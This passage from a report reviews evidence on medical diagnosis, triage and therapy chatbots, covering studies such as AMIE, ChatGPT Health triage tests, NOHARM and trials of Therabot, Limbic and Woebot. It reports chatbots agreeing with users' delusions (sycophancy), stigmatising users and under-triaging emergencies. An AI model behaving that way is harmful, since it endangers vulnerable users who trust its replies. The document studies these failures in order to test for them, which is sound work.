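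To find out where the advantage came from, the researchers gave AMIE the transcripts of the physicians' consultations and asked it for a diagnosis. Its diagnoses were about as accurate as those it made from its own consultations. This suggests that AMIE asked questions about as well as the physicians did, and was better at interpreting the answers. An automated grader scored this part of the experiment. Its scores were less favourable to AMIE than the specialists' were, and showed no significant advantage over the physicians in the first three diagnoses on the list.

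Unlike an actor with a script, a real patient with a fever may not think a recent tooth extraction worth mentioning, or may describe it in a way that hides its importance. Tu and colleagues also tested AMIE in consultations with computer-simulated patients. It handled many different personalities but diagnosed less well when the patient had low English literacy.

Other research tests diagnostic reasoning without the interview. In *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (*Science*, April 2026), Peter Brodeur and colleagues reported that a reasoning model outperformed physicians on diagnostic tasks. The model worked from notes that somebody else had written, so the result supports using it for second opinions more than for interviewing patients.

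### A hundred patients in a Boston clinic

Between April and November 2025, a later version of AMIE took histories from real patients at a primary care practice in Boston. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, report that 100 adults completed a text chat with it up to five days before an urgent care appointment. During each chat, AMIE kept an updated summary of the patient, a working list of diagnoses and a note of missing information, and used these to choose the next question. Before giving an assessment, it summarised the history and asked the patient for corrections. The patient's physician received the transcript and a summary before the visit.

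Eight weeks later, three internists who had not seen AMIE's output reviewed the medical records and settled on a final diagnosis for the 98 patients who had kept their appointments. AMIE's list included that diagnosis in 88 cases (90%), placing it among the first three entries in 73 (75%) and at the top in 55 (56%). Other physicians compared AMIE's work with that of the treating physicians without knowing which was which. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in the safety and appropriateness of the proposed treatment. More of the treating physicians' plans got the top mark for practicality (91 of 98, against 73 of AMIE's) and for cost (86 against 66).

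The treating physicians could examine the patient and read the medical record, and they also had AMIE's transcript, so it is impressive that AMIE came so close. But the 90% figure calls for caution, because in 52 of the 98 cases no test confirmed the final diagnosis and the internists had to rely on a clinician's judgement. In many of these 52 cases, that clinician had received AMIE's list before seeing the patient, so the standard used to assess AMIE was not fully independent of it. AMIE's accuracy tended to be higher in the 52 cases than in the 46 where a test confirmed the diagnosis.

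The meaning of the figures also depends on who reads the list. A physician can use a list of seven possible diagnoses that includes the right one 90% of the time, but a person at home is likely to pay most attention to the first entry, which was wrong in 43 of 98 cases.

A much larger trial tested PreA, a chatbot that takes a patient's history before a specialist consultation. Tao, Zhou and colleagues published the trial, which included 2,069 patients and 111 specialists, in *Nature Medicine* in January 2026. Brodeur and colleagues cite it as evidence that such a chatbot makes consultations more efficient and makes care seem better coordinated to those involved. Both benefits matter to a clinic with a long queue, but neither outcome would reveal a rare disease that the chatbot's questions had missed.

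### What the clinic study could not show

A physician watched every AMIE chat live on a shared screen. The physician had to stop the chat if the patient or someone else was at risk of harm, the conversation caused serious distress, AMIE's output could do clinical harm, or the patient asked to stop. Nobody had to stop any of the 100 chats, but by the 3/*n* rule, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. At that rate, a service that handles 10,000 chats a year would have about 300 that a physician ought to stop.

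Even this bound applies only to patients like the ones in the study. Clinic staff had already judged that none of them needed emergency care. The researchers excluded patients with a known pregnancy, a mental health complaint or a primary language other than English. Patients also had to have a single main complaint and use a computer rather than a phone. The clinic scheduled 1,452 urgent care visits in that period, and 114 patients started a chat. They were younger than the clinic's usual urgent care patients.

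There were good reasons for these exclusions. For example, nobody had validated AMIE for psychiatric complaints. But together they removed many of the people whose cases are most likely to be unusual. The researchers did not count the unusual cases that remained. If there were five, the absence of stops among them would be compatible with a true rate of about 45%. (This is the exact bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/5), since the 3/*n* shortcut is too rough here.)

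Two patients initially got past the exclusions because the clinic had recorded a different reason for their visit. In the chat, one wanted to talk about pregnancy and the other about mental health. The researchers removed both from the study, as their protocol required. A live service can't remove such patients, so it has to recognise them during the conversation and have somewhere to send them.

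The supervising physicians stopped none of the chats, but they did make remarks to three patients: one to ask about symptoms and rule out an emergency, one to explain when to seek emergency care, and one to correct AMIE's statement that a past operation was still to come. Three remarks in 100 chats are compatible with a true rate of about 7.6%. Two of the three concerned emergencies, when a user on their own would most need help. The supervisor also spoke with each patient after the chat to correct any errors, so the study can't show what would have happened if the patient had logged off instead.

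Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge most of these limitations. They note that patients who know a doctor is watching may behave differently, and that the study did not test how AMIE handles real emergencies, because no patient in it went to emergency care. Their evidence supports using AMIE as an intake tool for preselected patients who will see a physician within days, but we can infer very little from it about a symptom checker that anyone can use at any hour.

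### How an interview goes wrong

The simplest failure is leaving out an important question. For example, a patient with fever and aching muscles may have come back from West Africa ten days ago. If the chatbot's questions don't cover travel, its advice to rest and drink fluids may be sensible for the symptoms alone, but the patient could have malaria. The summary would also leave out the trip, so a busy physician would see nothing wrong with it.

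In the Boston study, physicians rated how completely AMIE had taken each history. They gave unfavourable marks for past illnesses in two of 98 cases, for family history in four and for medicines in one. In 43 cases they accepted that AMIE had not gone into family history. These are good results, but such ratings work best for the standard headings of a history. A reader will notice a missing question about medicines but can easily overlook a missing question about travel unless they already suspect malaria.

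A stricter test is to list the decisive facts of each case in advance and record whether the model's questions bring them out. For the traveller, these would be the destination, the date of return and any preventive tablets taken. The team can then give the model all the facts, much as Tu and colleagues gave AMIE the physicians' transcripts. If the model gets the case right from the full facts but wrong after its own interview, the problem is its questioning, and more medical knowledge won't help. The team should report the share of decisive facts that the model's questions brought out in each case group.

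Another failure is settling on one diagnosis too early, which doctors call premature closure. Suppose a chatbot starts by rating indigestion four times as likely as a heart problem. It asks about nausea, and the patient says yes. If nausea is about equally common in both conditions, the odds should stay at four to one, because an answer changes the odds only to the extent that it is more likely under one diagnosis than the other. Asking whether climbing stairs brings on the pain could change the odds a lot. A chatbot that chooses its questions to fit indigestion can collect many answers consistent with that diagnosis that barely change the odds.

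Brodeur and colleagues looked for something like this in AMIE's logs, which recorded its working list of diagnoses and stated confidence at every turn. In the 55 conversations that ended with the right diagnosis at the top, accuracy improved during the chat. In the others it ended about where it started. Some of that contrast is inevitable, because the researchers sorted the conversations by how they ended. It is more worrying that AMIE's stated confidence rose in both groups, and its uncertainty at the end did not differ significantly between them. A physician could not use a rise in AMIE's confidence during a chat to judge whether it was right. The researchers note that physicians' own confidence is no better a guide to their accuracy.

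The system can also stop asking questions too soon because it accepts the patient's own explanation. People rarely describe only their symptoms, and may add that their reflux is back or that their sister had the same thing and it was nothing. Such explanations are often right, so they are worth considering. A tester can measure their effect by running the same case with and without the explanation. The Mount Sinai test of ChatGPT Health included such a comparison.

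### Advice on urgency

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results of the Mount Sinai test. ChatGPT Health chose among four levels of urgency: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. The 60 vignettes were 30 scenarios, each written with and without objective data such as laboratory values and vital signs. The 16 conditions varied the patient's race and gender, whether there was an obstacle to getting care, and whether family or friends played the symptoms down. In half of the vignettes, the physicians who set the standard accepted either of two neighbouring levels.

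The remark from family or friends affected the advice in these borderline cases, where the recommendation shifted in 32 of 240 responses with the remark and 8 of 240 without it. By the study's own standard, hardly any of the shifted answers can have been dangerous, because only about three of all 480 borderline responses fell below the range that the physicians accepted. In clear cases that needed a doctor within two days or sooner, the remark had no significant effect. ChatGPT Health under-triaged 15 of 112 responses with it and 20 of 112 without it. So the reassurance influenced the advice mainly where physicians would accept either answer. However, the clear cases come from only seven scenarios, too few to conclude that reassurance never leads the model to miss a real emergency.

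The headline result, that ChatGPT Health under-triaged more than half of emergencies, rests on 33 of 64 responses (51.6%). The supplement to the article shows how little variety lies behind the 64. They come from two scenarios, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, usually in people with type 1 diabetes), each in two versions and 16 conditions. The supplement also gives results for four classic emergencies that are not part of the 64. The numbers below are the responses that advised less than emergency care:

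| Scenario | With objective data | Without objective data |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 5 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection together | 0 of 64 | 0 of 64 |

The asthma scenario accounts for 28 of the 33 failures. Including the four classic emergencies lowers the overall failure rate from 52% to 17%. Neither figure is an estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misses an emergency in real life, because both depend on which scenarios the researchers wrote. The rate would rise with a few more scenarios like the asthma case and fall with a few more stroke scenarios.

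But the asthma result is still a serious finding about that case. The 36-year-old patient had been wheezing for 12 hours despite using a rescue inhaler four times. In the version with objective data, the patient's breathing power was about 60% of their personal best and their blood carbon dioxide was slightly raised. Fast breathing during an asthma attack usually lowers carbon dioxide, so a raised level can mean that the patient is tiring and may soon be unable to breathe adequately. ChatGPT Health's replies repeatedly cited the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring, and advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

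Ramaswamy and colleagues call asthma and ketoacidosis "evolving" emergencies because the danger depends on where the patient's condition is heading. A stroke or anaphylaxis usually has unmistakable signs from the start. A system would plausibly do worse when it has to infer how a condition will develop, which fits what other tests find for atypical presentations. This is still a hypothesis that needs many more cases, since there were only two evolving scenarios and the product mostly got one of them right.

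ChatGPT Health more often gave advice that was too urgent. In the clear cases, 119 of 480 responses were too urgent and 43 were not urgent enough. When the right answer was to stay at home and the message contained no objective data, it told the patient to see a doctor in 61 of 64 responses. Making all advice more urgent in response to the asthma result would send even more people to clinics unnecessarily. The two error rates need separate limits, and a team should check both after any change.

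The researchers ran the tests over three days in January 2026 and logged the model behind the product as GPT-5-mini, a small model. The figures may therefore not describe the version people use now. The researchers also tested whether a crisis message appeared in scenarios about suicidal thoughts.

### Does the answer format cause the failure?

Each prompt in the study included instructions for ChatGPT Health to rely only on the information in the message and to pick exactly one letter, even if it would normally ask questions first. In *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) argue that these instructions turned a conversation into an exam and caused much of the under-triage. They tested five models on 17 scenarios of their own. The models chose the right level of urgency 70.1% of the time when the scenarios were presented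 as ordinary patient messages with no restrictions on the reply, compared with 63.6% in the exam format.

Their most striking experiment used a single asthma case. Each model answered it 25 times with a forced letter and 25 times in free text. The table gives the number of replies that recommended emergency care:

| Model | Forced letter | Free text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4 of 25 (16%) | 25 of 25 |
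| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |

For the first three models, the clinical content was the same and only the form of the answer changed. A tester looking only at the letter answers would have concluded that GPT-5.2 could not recognise the emergency, although it recommended emergency care every time it answered in its own words. All five models also got the researchers' own version of the diabetic ketoacidosis case right in every trial.

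The replication has limits, many of which Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge. They could not test ChatGPT Health, which was not available in Australia. Language models wrote the scenarios under a clinician's direction and also judged the free-text replies. Of the five models tested, Claude Opus 4.6 also helped write the scenarios and judge the replies, and GPT-5.2 also served as a judge. The 25 repeats show that the effect is reliable for one asthma case, but not how many other cases it affects.

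The researchers also ran some of the original study's prompts word for word, and these results fit their title less well. GPT-5.2 chose emergency care in all 16 conditions of the original asthma case without objective data, even though it had to answer with a letter. ChatGPT Health had failed in 15 of those 16. The forced letter therefore can't fully explain the failures, and the model or the product must also have contributed. Claude Opus 4.6 always answered correctly with letters on the researchers' own asthma case, but on the original prompts it chose emergency care in only 7 of 16 conditions for asthma and 9 of 16 for ketoacidosis. Its answers were especially inconsistent when the message included the reassuring remark from family or friends. Removing the restrictions improved some models' results and worsened others'.

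The two papers show that the model, the wording and the answer format all affect whether an emergency gets the right label. ChatGPT Health repeatedly under-triaged one asthma case in the format that Ramaswamy and colleagues used. Forcing a model to answer with a single letter can also hide advice that would have been safe. Neither paper establishes how often models miss emergencies in general, and the reply doesn't show that ordinary conversation is safe. With realistic patient messages and no restrictions, 5 of 25 responses to the asthma case still failed to recommend emergency care.

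Someone who has to approve a product should therefore test it in the format in which it will give its advice. If a clinic's software makes the model fill in an urgency field, and staff sort patients by that field, the test should cover the letter the model is forced to choose, and good free-text results offer little reassurance. If patients read free text, the team needs to find out what a worried person would do after reading it. After reading "Get seen urgently", one person might go to hospital and another might book an appointment for later in the week.

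Both studies also need more scenarios rather than more repeats. By the 3/*n* rule, claiming an under-triage rate below 1% requires about 300 different emergencies without a failure, and many of these should be evolving emergencies. Some tests should also let the system ask questions. Neither study allowed an exchange of messages, so we can't tell whether the system would have avoided the errors if it had asked for the patient's usual peak flow or asked whether the wheezing was getting worse.

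### Harm from what the advice leaves out

A triage label is a single decision, but a model's advice to a physician about a patient may include a dozen tests, drugs and warnings, and the harm may come from leaving one out. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark that measures harm from such advice. Its 100 cases are based on questions that primary care physicians sent to specialists at Stanford, and each case has ten variants with changed details that should not alter the advice.

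For every case, the researchers listed possible actions, such as ordering a particular scan or starting a particular drug. Three physicians rated each action from 1 to 9. Actions scoring 7 or more belonged in the advice, and those scoring 3 or less did not. Leaving out an action that scored 9 was a potentially severe error of omission, and recommending one that scored 1 was a potentially severe error of commission. An error counted as severe only if all three physicians had rated it so.

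In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced skin cancer had a severe reaction to an infusion of nivolumab, an immunotherapy drug. Her next dose was due in two weeks, and she wanted to continue. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling that dose, contacting her oncologist and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. The older Gemini 2.5 Pro advised giving it more slowly, after drugs to dampen any reaction. Its plan was detailed and included careful monitoring, so a hurried reader could easily take it for the more thorough answer.

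The mid-2026 version of the benchmark covers 20 general and medical language models and four clinical tools that use retrieval. The share of cases with potential for severe harm ranged from 2.9% to 24.6% across these systems, and the clinical tools did best. The researchers calculated that doing nothing had potential for severe harm in 37% of cases. Every system did better than that, so it would be unfair to judge them only by the harm their advice can do. But doing nothing is a weak comparison, because a clinic is usually choosing between a physician with the tool and a physician without it.

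More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, which are harder for a professional to catch when checking the output. A reviewer can see a wrong drug on the page and question it, but has to think of a missing blood test unprompted, as with the missing question about travel. Every model also did worse on the variants with changed details, so an extra old illness in the patient's record can make a case harder for a model without making it medically different.

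The scoring probably overstates the problem in some ways. An automated grader often counted an action as missing if the advice implied it without stating it. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a physician may provide routinely. Wu and colleagues describe the harm figures as indicators for a selected set of cases, not as rates of real harm. Most of the cases were puzzling but not acute, so the results provide little evidence about emergencies.

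The test may also be biased in the other direction. Eight language models suggested actions for the list, and physicians then reviewed and rated the suggestions. If all eight models missed an important step in an unusual case, the list could omit it, and a model under test would not be penalized for missing it too. A team that builds its own test could reduce this risk by having specialists list the essential actions before seeing any model's suggestions.

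Wu and colleagues also tested whether a model helps physicians with such cases. In a randomised study, 101 physicians each wrote plans for six cases. They used ordinary reference sources for two, had access to GPT-5.4 for two, and could use any resource they liked for the other two. The physicians' plans scored higher when they were allowed to use AI, but still scored below those of the leading models alone. The physicians left out many appropriate recommendations that GPT-5.4 had given them. When they used the chatbot, they sent it an average of 1.8 messages per case. If they had added all of GPT-5.4's recommendations to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the physicians' plans or GPT-5.4's responses to them.

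Some of this gap may again come from the scoring, which rewards plans that spell everything out, while physicians may have skipped steps they considered obvious. Even so, the physicians and the model missed different things, so a second reader can help. This was also true between models. Review by a model from a different company improved the score by an average of 2.6 points more than a model's review of its own answer, although the benefit depended on a strong model making the final revision. A clinic can't use the model's own score to judge how well a physician and the model will perform together, because the physician may discard the recommendation that the clinic bought the system to provide.

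## Testing a system that offers therapy

A blood test or scan will often reveal that a chatbot got a diagnosis wrong, but therapy seldom offers such a check. If someone writes that they dread going back to work, a therapist might ask about the dread, suggest an exercise or say very little, and any of these could be a good reply. Most trials of therapy chatbots therefore measure whether users feel better after a few weeks. The results describe the average user and depend heavily on what the comparison group received.

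### Therabot and the waiting list

The best-known trial tested Therabot, a Dartmouth College chatbot that runs on a language model trained further on expert-written therapy dialogues. Heinz and colleagues published the results in *NEJM AI* in March 2025. According to the National Elf Service's review of the trial, *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, the 210 participants were adults who had symptoms of major depression or generalised anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers randomly assigned 106 of them to Therabot and 104 to a waiting list. The app prompted its users daily for four weeks, and they could keep using it without prompts for another four.

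After four weeks, scores on the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire that runs from 0 to 27, had fallen by an average of 6.13 points with Therabot and 2.63 on the waiting list. After eight weeks, they had fallen by 7.93 and 4.22. Anxiety and weight concerns also improved more with Therabot, by about 0.8 standard deviations at four weeks, which is usually considered a large effect.

Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* reports that depression symptoms fell by an average of 51% in the Therabot group. At eight weeks, people on the waiting list had improved by more than half as much, so a good part of that reduction would probably have happened without the app. Nicholas Jacobson, the senior author, compares the results to those of the best outpatient therapy, but the researchers assigned nobody to a human therapist, so his comparison relies on studies of other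 patients.

Even the difference between the two groups can overstate the software's effect. People tend to join a trial when they feel bad, and many then improve without help. Comparison with a waiting list accounts for this improvement, but not for the effects of attention and hope. People given a new app expect to feel better, which may influence their answers on the questionnaire. Those on the waiting list know they have received nothing, and may put off looking for other help because they expect to get the app later.

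Suppose, with invented numbers, that people left to themselves would improve by 3 points. People on the waiting list improve by only 2 because some stop looking for help. App users improve by 6, of which 3 would have happened anyway, 2 come from attention and hope, and 1 from the therapeutic content. The trial would show a benefit of 4 points, although the content contributed only 1.

A waiting list is still a reasonable comparison for a clinic whose patients would otherwise have to wait. The head of one British mental health trust told the BBC that waits for psychological therapy there exceeded a year. But comparing a chatbot with a waiting list doesn't show whether a clinic should buy the chatbot or give patients a workbook.

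### Chatbots against other kinds of help

McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues (2026), in *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI*, compared Limbic Care, a CBT app with a chatbot, with a digital workbook based on the same curriculum. CBT teaches people to notice and change unhelpful thoughts and habits. For six weeks, 540 US adults with raised anxiety or depression scores had either the app or the workbook. App users opened their material 2.4 times as often and spent 3.8 times as long on it, but symptoms fell by about the same amount in both groups. Limbic's chief executive is a co-author, but bias in the company's favour is unlikely to explain the similar fall in symptoms.

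Anxiety fell more among people who chose to use the app's most personalised feature. The researchers treat the idea that the feature caused this as a hypothesis for further study, since those people may have been more motivated to begin with.

In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary ChatGPT with ChatMind, an app that follows a method called solution-focused therapy. They assigned 147 adults to ChatMind, ChatGPT or no chatbot for three weeks. Both chatbot groups did better on the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire, than the group with no chatbot, but by less than the roughly 3.3 points that patients would typically notice. Neither chatbot was clearly better than the other. Dropout was high, and only 17 of the 44 people in the ChatMind group completed all nine sessions.

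The largest of these trials assigned 995 distressed Israeli students to a chatbot called Kai, weekly in-person group therapy, or a waiting list. According to Vidal's *Bénéfices d'une IA conversationnelle sur les symptômes anxieux et le bienêtre d'étudiants*, anxiety fell by about a point with Kai and rose in the other two groups, a difference of roughly two points in Kai's favor against each. Surprisingly, group therapy with a psychologist did no better against anxiety than waiting. The therapy groups had about 20 members, so they may have been a weak comparison.

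All four trials used the PHQ-9, which makes it possible to set their depression results side by side:

| Chatbot | Compared with | Extra fall in PHQ-9 score |
|---|---|---|
| Therabot | Waiting list | 3.5 points |
| ChatMind | No treatment | 2.7 points |
| ChatGPT | No treatment | 2.5 points |
| Kai | Waiting list | 2.0 points (not significant after adjustment) |
| Kai | Group therapy | 0.7 points (not significant after adjustment) |
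| ChatMind | ChatGPT | 0.2 points (not significant) |
| Limbic Care | Workbook | No significant difference |

Participants and length of treatment differed between the rows, so the table can't be used to rank the products. But the advantage is largest when the comparison group received nothing, and small or absent when it received something.

Pooled results are also modest. Yesil (2026), in *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value*, summarises a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials that found an effect on depression of 0.21 standard deviations, though a stricter analysis could not exclude zero. It found no significant effect on anxiety, and 14 of the trials had a high risk of bias. Another meta-analysis, *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression*, found an effect of 0.40 on depression and close to zero on anxiety. Yesil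 (2026), in *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress*, reports that even a year's access to a chatbot did not reduce anxiety or depression in new and expectant mothers.

### The people the trials left out

People with unusual conditions were unlikely to get into these trials. Therabot's registry entry, which Veeva's *chatbot for depression anxiety and eating disorders* reproduces, excludes people in treatment for active suicidality, bipolar disorder or active psychosis. The Limbic trial excluded anyone who reported a risk of self-harm, drank ten or more units of alcohol a week, used drugs more than weekly, or had recently changed their psychiatric medication. The Kai trial excluded students with suicidal thoughts or in a psychotic crisis. These are sensible protections for volunteers, but a public app doesn't screen its users this way. McFadyen and colleagues' finding of no difference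 in adverse events applies only to people who passed the screening.

A trial can enroll some unusual cases without detecting them. The Therabot trial's registered exclusion covers people already in treatment, so someone with undiagnosed bipolar disorder could have joined. If a manic episode then began, that person might have reported more energy and a better mood, and their depression score could have fallen, which the trial would have counted as an improvement.

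Staff also reviewed Therabot's replies after the app had sent them, and contacted the participant if a reply was inappropriate. The Center for Technology and Behavioral Health, the Dartmouth centre behind the trial, reports 15 interventions over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts and 13 corrections of replies that, for example, gave medical advice. About 100 people used the app and sent an average of 260 messages each, or about 26,000 in total. That is one correction per 2,000 messages, or one for every eight users if each correction concerned a different person. An operator should report errors per user as well as per message, because an error rate that seems negligible per message can still affect a substantial share of users.

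Therabot and its staff together produced the good outcomes. Michael Heinz, the first author, said that the team had to be ready to intervene immediately, and that no generative AI system was ready to work in mental health entirely on its own.

In the Woebot trial, software provided much of this protection. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health* (2025) compared two versions of Woebot, an app that delivers CBT exercises, in 160 adults over two weeks. One used a language model and the other followed fixed rules. The trial measured satisfaction, the user's bond with the app and safety, but not symptoms. Under Woebot Health's protocol (2023), participants could join with or without a clinical problem. Satisfaction and bond were similar in both groups. The generative version accurately reflected the user's problem back 98% of the time, compared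 with 69% for the rule-based version.

Reviewers read all 2,207 of the model's replies and found no breach of the rules against giving medical advice, diagnosing, using offensive language or going off topic. If the replies were independent, the 3/*n* rule would put the 95% upper bound on the breach rate at about 0.14%. But the replies went to only 81 people, and for a failure that depends on the user, the bound is closer to 3.7%. The app also withheld from the model any message that a separate program had flagged as a possible sign of danger. At least 17 of the 81 users wrote such a message, so the test left out the messages that would have been hardest to answer correctly.

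One reply passed the review even though the reviewers thought it undesirable. A user had written only that they were hungover, and the app replied that this "can mean having a good time and creating memories". This wouldn't matter to most people with a hangover, but someone trying to stop drinking might take it as permission to drink. None of the rules covered that possibility.

### What counts as an error

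Many replies in a therapy conversation can be good, so a tester can't mark it against a single right answer. A more practical method is to decide for each case which replies would be unacceptable and which facts the conversation has to bring out, and have clinicians mark the transcript on both.

Treating a delusion as fact is unacceptable in nearly any case. "It must be exhausting to have your neighbours listening to your thoughts" sounds kind, but it treats the listening as real. "That sounds frightening, and I can see you're worn out. How have you been sleeping?" responds to the distress without confirming the belief. A good reply can also correct the belief briefly and move on to the distress, as OpenAI's sample reply about the aircraft did. It doesn't need to argue, since a blunt contradiction may end the conversation.

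Collusion is harder to spot because the same request may be harmless from someone else. A strict meal plan can be ordinary dieting advice, but a person with an eating disorder can use it to starve themselves. A chatbot can also make the mistake of stigmatizing a user. If it treats a person with schizophrenia as dangerous, or a person with alcohol dependence as hopeless, they may learn to hide the diagnosis from the next professional as well.

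Other errors come from questions the system doesn't ask, as in the medical interviews that never reached the question about travel. A user who complains of sleeping three hours a night may have insomnia, but if they don't feel tired and are full of plans, it could be mania. A user who asks how to argue less with their partner may be living with someone who controls their money and reads their phone, in which case advice to be more open could put them in danger.

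In all these examples, a reply can be confidently wrong even if it contains no number or citation. The user feels understood, and so has a reason to trust the reply instead of checking it.

### How agreement does harm

Language models tend to agree with the person they are talking to, which researchers call sycophancy. This comes partly from training on human ratings, because people often prefer replies that agree with them. It is often useful in therapy, because someone who feels ashamed or alone usually needs a sympathetic hearing first.

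A chatbot can do harm when it expresses sympathy in a way that accepts a false belief. Suppose a user wrongly believes that a colleague is secretly recording them. The chatbot sympathises with the fear and treats the recording as real. The model predicts each reply from the conversation so far, so a later reply that questioned the recording would now fit less well. The user, encouraged, adds that the colleague always has a phone on the desk. The chatbot accepts that too, and perhaps suggests keeping a log of suspicious behaviour, which the user will soon fill with ordinary events. By the tenth message the user may be planning a confrontation, even though no single reply looks outrageous.

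Simple odds show why the agreement misleads. Suppose the user begins by thinking the suspicion 20% likely, or odds of one to four. If the chatbot would agree whether or not the colleague was recording, the odds should stay where they are, as with the question about nausea. But the user may treat the chatbot as an independent judge and assume that it is twice as likely to agree with a true suspicion as with a false one. Each agreeing reply then doubles the odds. After five of them the odds are eight to one, and the user is 89% sure without having learned anything. (A person with a fixed delusion is already certain, so the calculation fits someone who still has doubts. That may also be the person whom a better reply could help most.)

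A friend might say the same things, but also gets tired, notices a change in behaviour or talks to someone else in the family. A chatbot is available all night, and its safeguards can weaken in very long conversations.

### A supportive reply that harms a few

This kind of harm doesn't require false beliefs. Suppose 1,000 users write, "It's my friend's birthday tonight and I can't face going. Is it OK to cancel?" and the chatbot replies that of course it's OK, that they should look after themselves, and that a real friend will understand.

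For 900 of the 1,000 users, cancelling is good advice. They are worn out, they rest, and after a month of such support they are 1 point better on a distress scale. The other 100 have social anxiety that is getting worse. Cancelling brings them immediate relief, which makes cancelling more tempting next time, and they never find out that the party would have been bearable. After a month of similar replies, they are 4 points worse.

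If a reply improves 900 people's scores by one point and worsens 100 people's by four, the average change is (900 × 1 − 100 × 4) / 1,000, an improvement of half a point. A trial would show a benefit. User ratings would look even better, since all 1,000 people might give the reply top marks that evening, including those it harmed. If the developer then trained the next version on those ratings, that version would give this reply more often.

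It would help if the chatbot asked whether the user has been cancelling a lot lately. A tired person would only have to send one more message, and someone who has cancelled four times this month will probably say so. The chatbot can then suggest going for half an hour. To find out whether the change works, a team has to study the anxious users as a separate group and follow them for weeks.

### Tests that look for these errors

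At the FAccT conference in 2025, Jared Moore and colleagues presented *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers*. They gave models descriptions of people with different conditions and asked, for instance, how willing the model would be to work closely with such a person. The answers showed more stigma towards alcohol dependence and schizophrenia than towards depression. They also sent the models messages that a therapist might hear from someone with delusions, such as one from a person who claims to be dead and wonders why everyone is acting normally. Models often failed to respond as clinical guidelines recommend, and some replies encouraged the delusion. Larger and newer models were not reliably better.

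Asking a chatbot about working with someone is an indirect test of how it treats a client. The delusion messages are closer to real use, but they don't show what happens over many turns. *The Psychogenic Machine*, a 2025 preprint by Au Yeung and colleagues, tested each of eight models on 16 scripted conversations of 12 turns, in which a user's false belief gradually grew. The models tended to go along with the belief and offered a safety intervention in only about a third of the turns that called for one. They did worse when the delusion was only implied. A fixed script can't react to a good reply, so it may make a model look worse than it would with a person who could change their mind. Developers have since replaced the models in both studies, so a buyer should rerun such tests on the current version.

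Clinicians' ratings can cover more ordinary conversations. For CounselBench, also from 2025, 100 mental health professionals rated answers to questions from a public counselling forum. Some answers came from language models and others from human therapists. The models scored well on several measures, but the professionals often flagged their answers for giving medical advice that they shouldn't have given. Language models that acted as graders gave higher marks and missed many of the safety problems, which is a reason not to leave the marking of therapy replies to a model alone. (VERA-MH, another benchmark that draws on clinical judgement, concentrates on suicide risk.)

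Ratings of whole sessions are often flattering. Limbic's press release, *Nature Medicine Study Shows AI Outperforms Therapists on Cognitive Behavioral Therapy*, describes a study in which clinicians rated sessions with 227 people without knowing who or what had conducted them. Limbic's system scored above the threshold for the top tenth of human sessions in 74.3% of its sessions. The scale measures how well a session follows CBT, so a high score doesn't establish that the client recovered or rule out that the system missed something outside the script. *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* (Dolan, 2026) reports a less favourable result from a similar method. The chatbot was strong on empathy but struggled to adapt its techniques to the individual. A system with that weakness would probably do worst with unusual clients.

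Simulated users let a team test a system on clients with hidden mania, psychosis or abuse without putting anyone at risk. *Large Language Model–Based Behavioral Activation Chatbot for Young People With Depression* (Kuhlmeier, Hanschmann and colleagues, 2026) combined simulated users with evaluation by clinical experts. A useful test set would pair each ordinary complaint with a version that hides one of these problems, and run both for at least a dozen turns.

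### Should a chatbot have this role?

The main argument for therapy chatbots is that there are too few providers. Jacobson says that for every available provider in the United States, there are about 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety alone. He doesn't claim that software can replace in-person care, but he wants it to reach people who will never get that care. In Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults*, the researchers behind the Kai trial similarly describe the technology as best suited to supporting other care or to early intervention.

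Moore and colleagues argue that a chatbot should not be a therapist, because a therapeutic relationship requires human qualities, such as an identity and a stake in what happens, that better models would still lack. On this view, a chatbot might still help to train therapists or do their paperwork. Some US states have already passed laws limiting AI therapy.

Therabot's users rated their bond with the app about as highly as outpatients rate theirs with a therapist. This seems to count against the objection, but the questionnaire only measures how the relationship feels to the client. A human therapist can also worry about a missed appointment and can lose their licence. The main disagreement is whether such concern and accountability are essential to therapy or only to its safety, and symptom scores can't settle it. If they matter mostly for safety, a supervised service can supply some of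 them, as the Dartmouth staff did when they contacted participants about a bad reply.

The scarcity of therapy is a good reason to offer people something while they wait, but that doesn't have to be a chatbot. In the Limbic trial, a workbook relieved symptoms about as well as the chatbot, without the risk of agreeing with a user's delusion. The chatbot's clearest advantage was that people used it more. That could matter a great deal for someone who would never open a workbook, provided that a person is watching for users whom the extra conversation harms.

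## Testing responses to suicide risk and other crises

Most of the therapy trials excluded people at risk of suicide, but a publicly available chatbot will get messages from them, so tests need to include such messages. Tests also need to score every part of the reply, because a chatbot can refuse a dangerous request and still not give the person the help they need.

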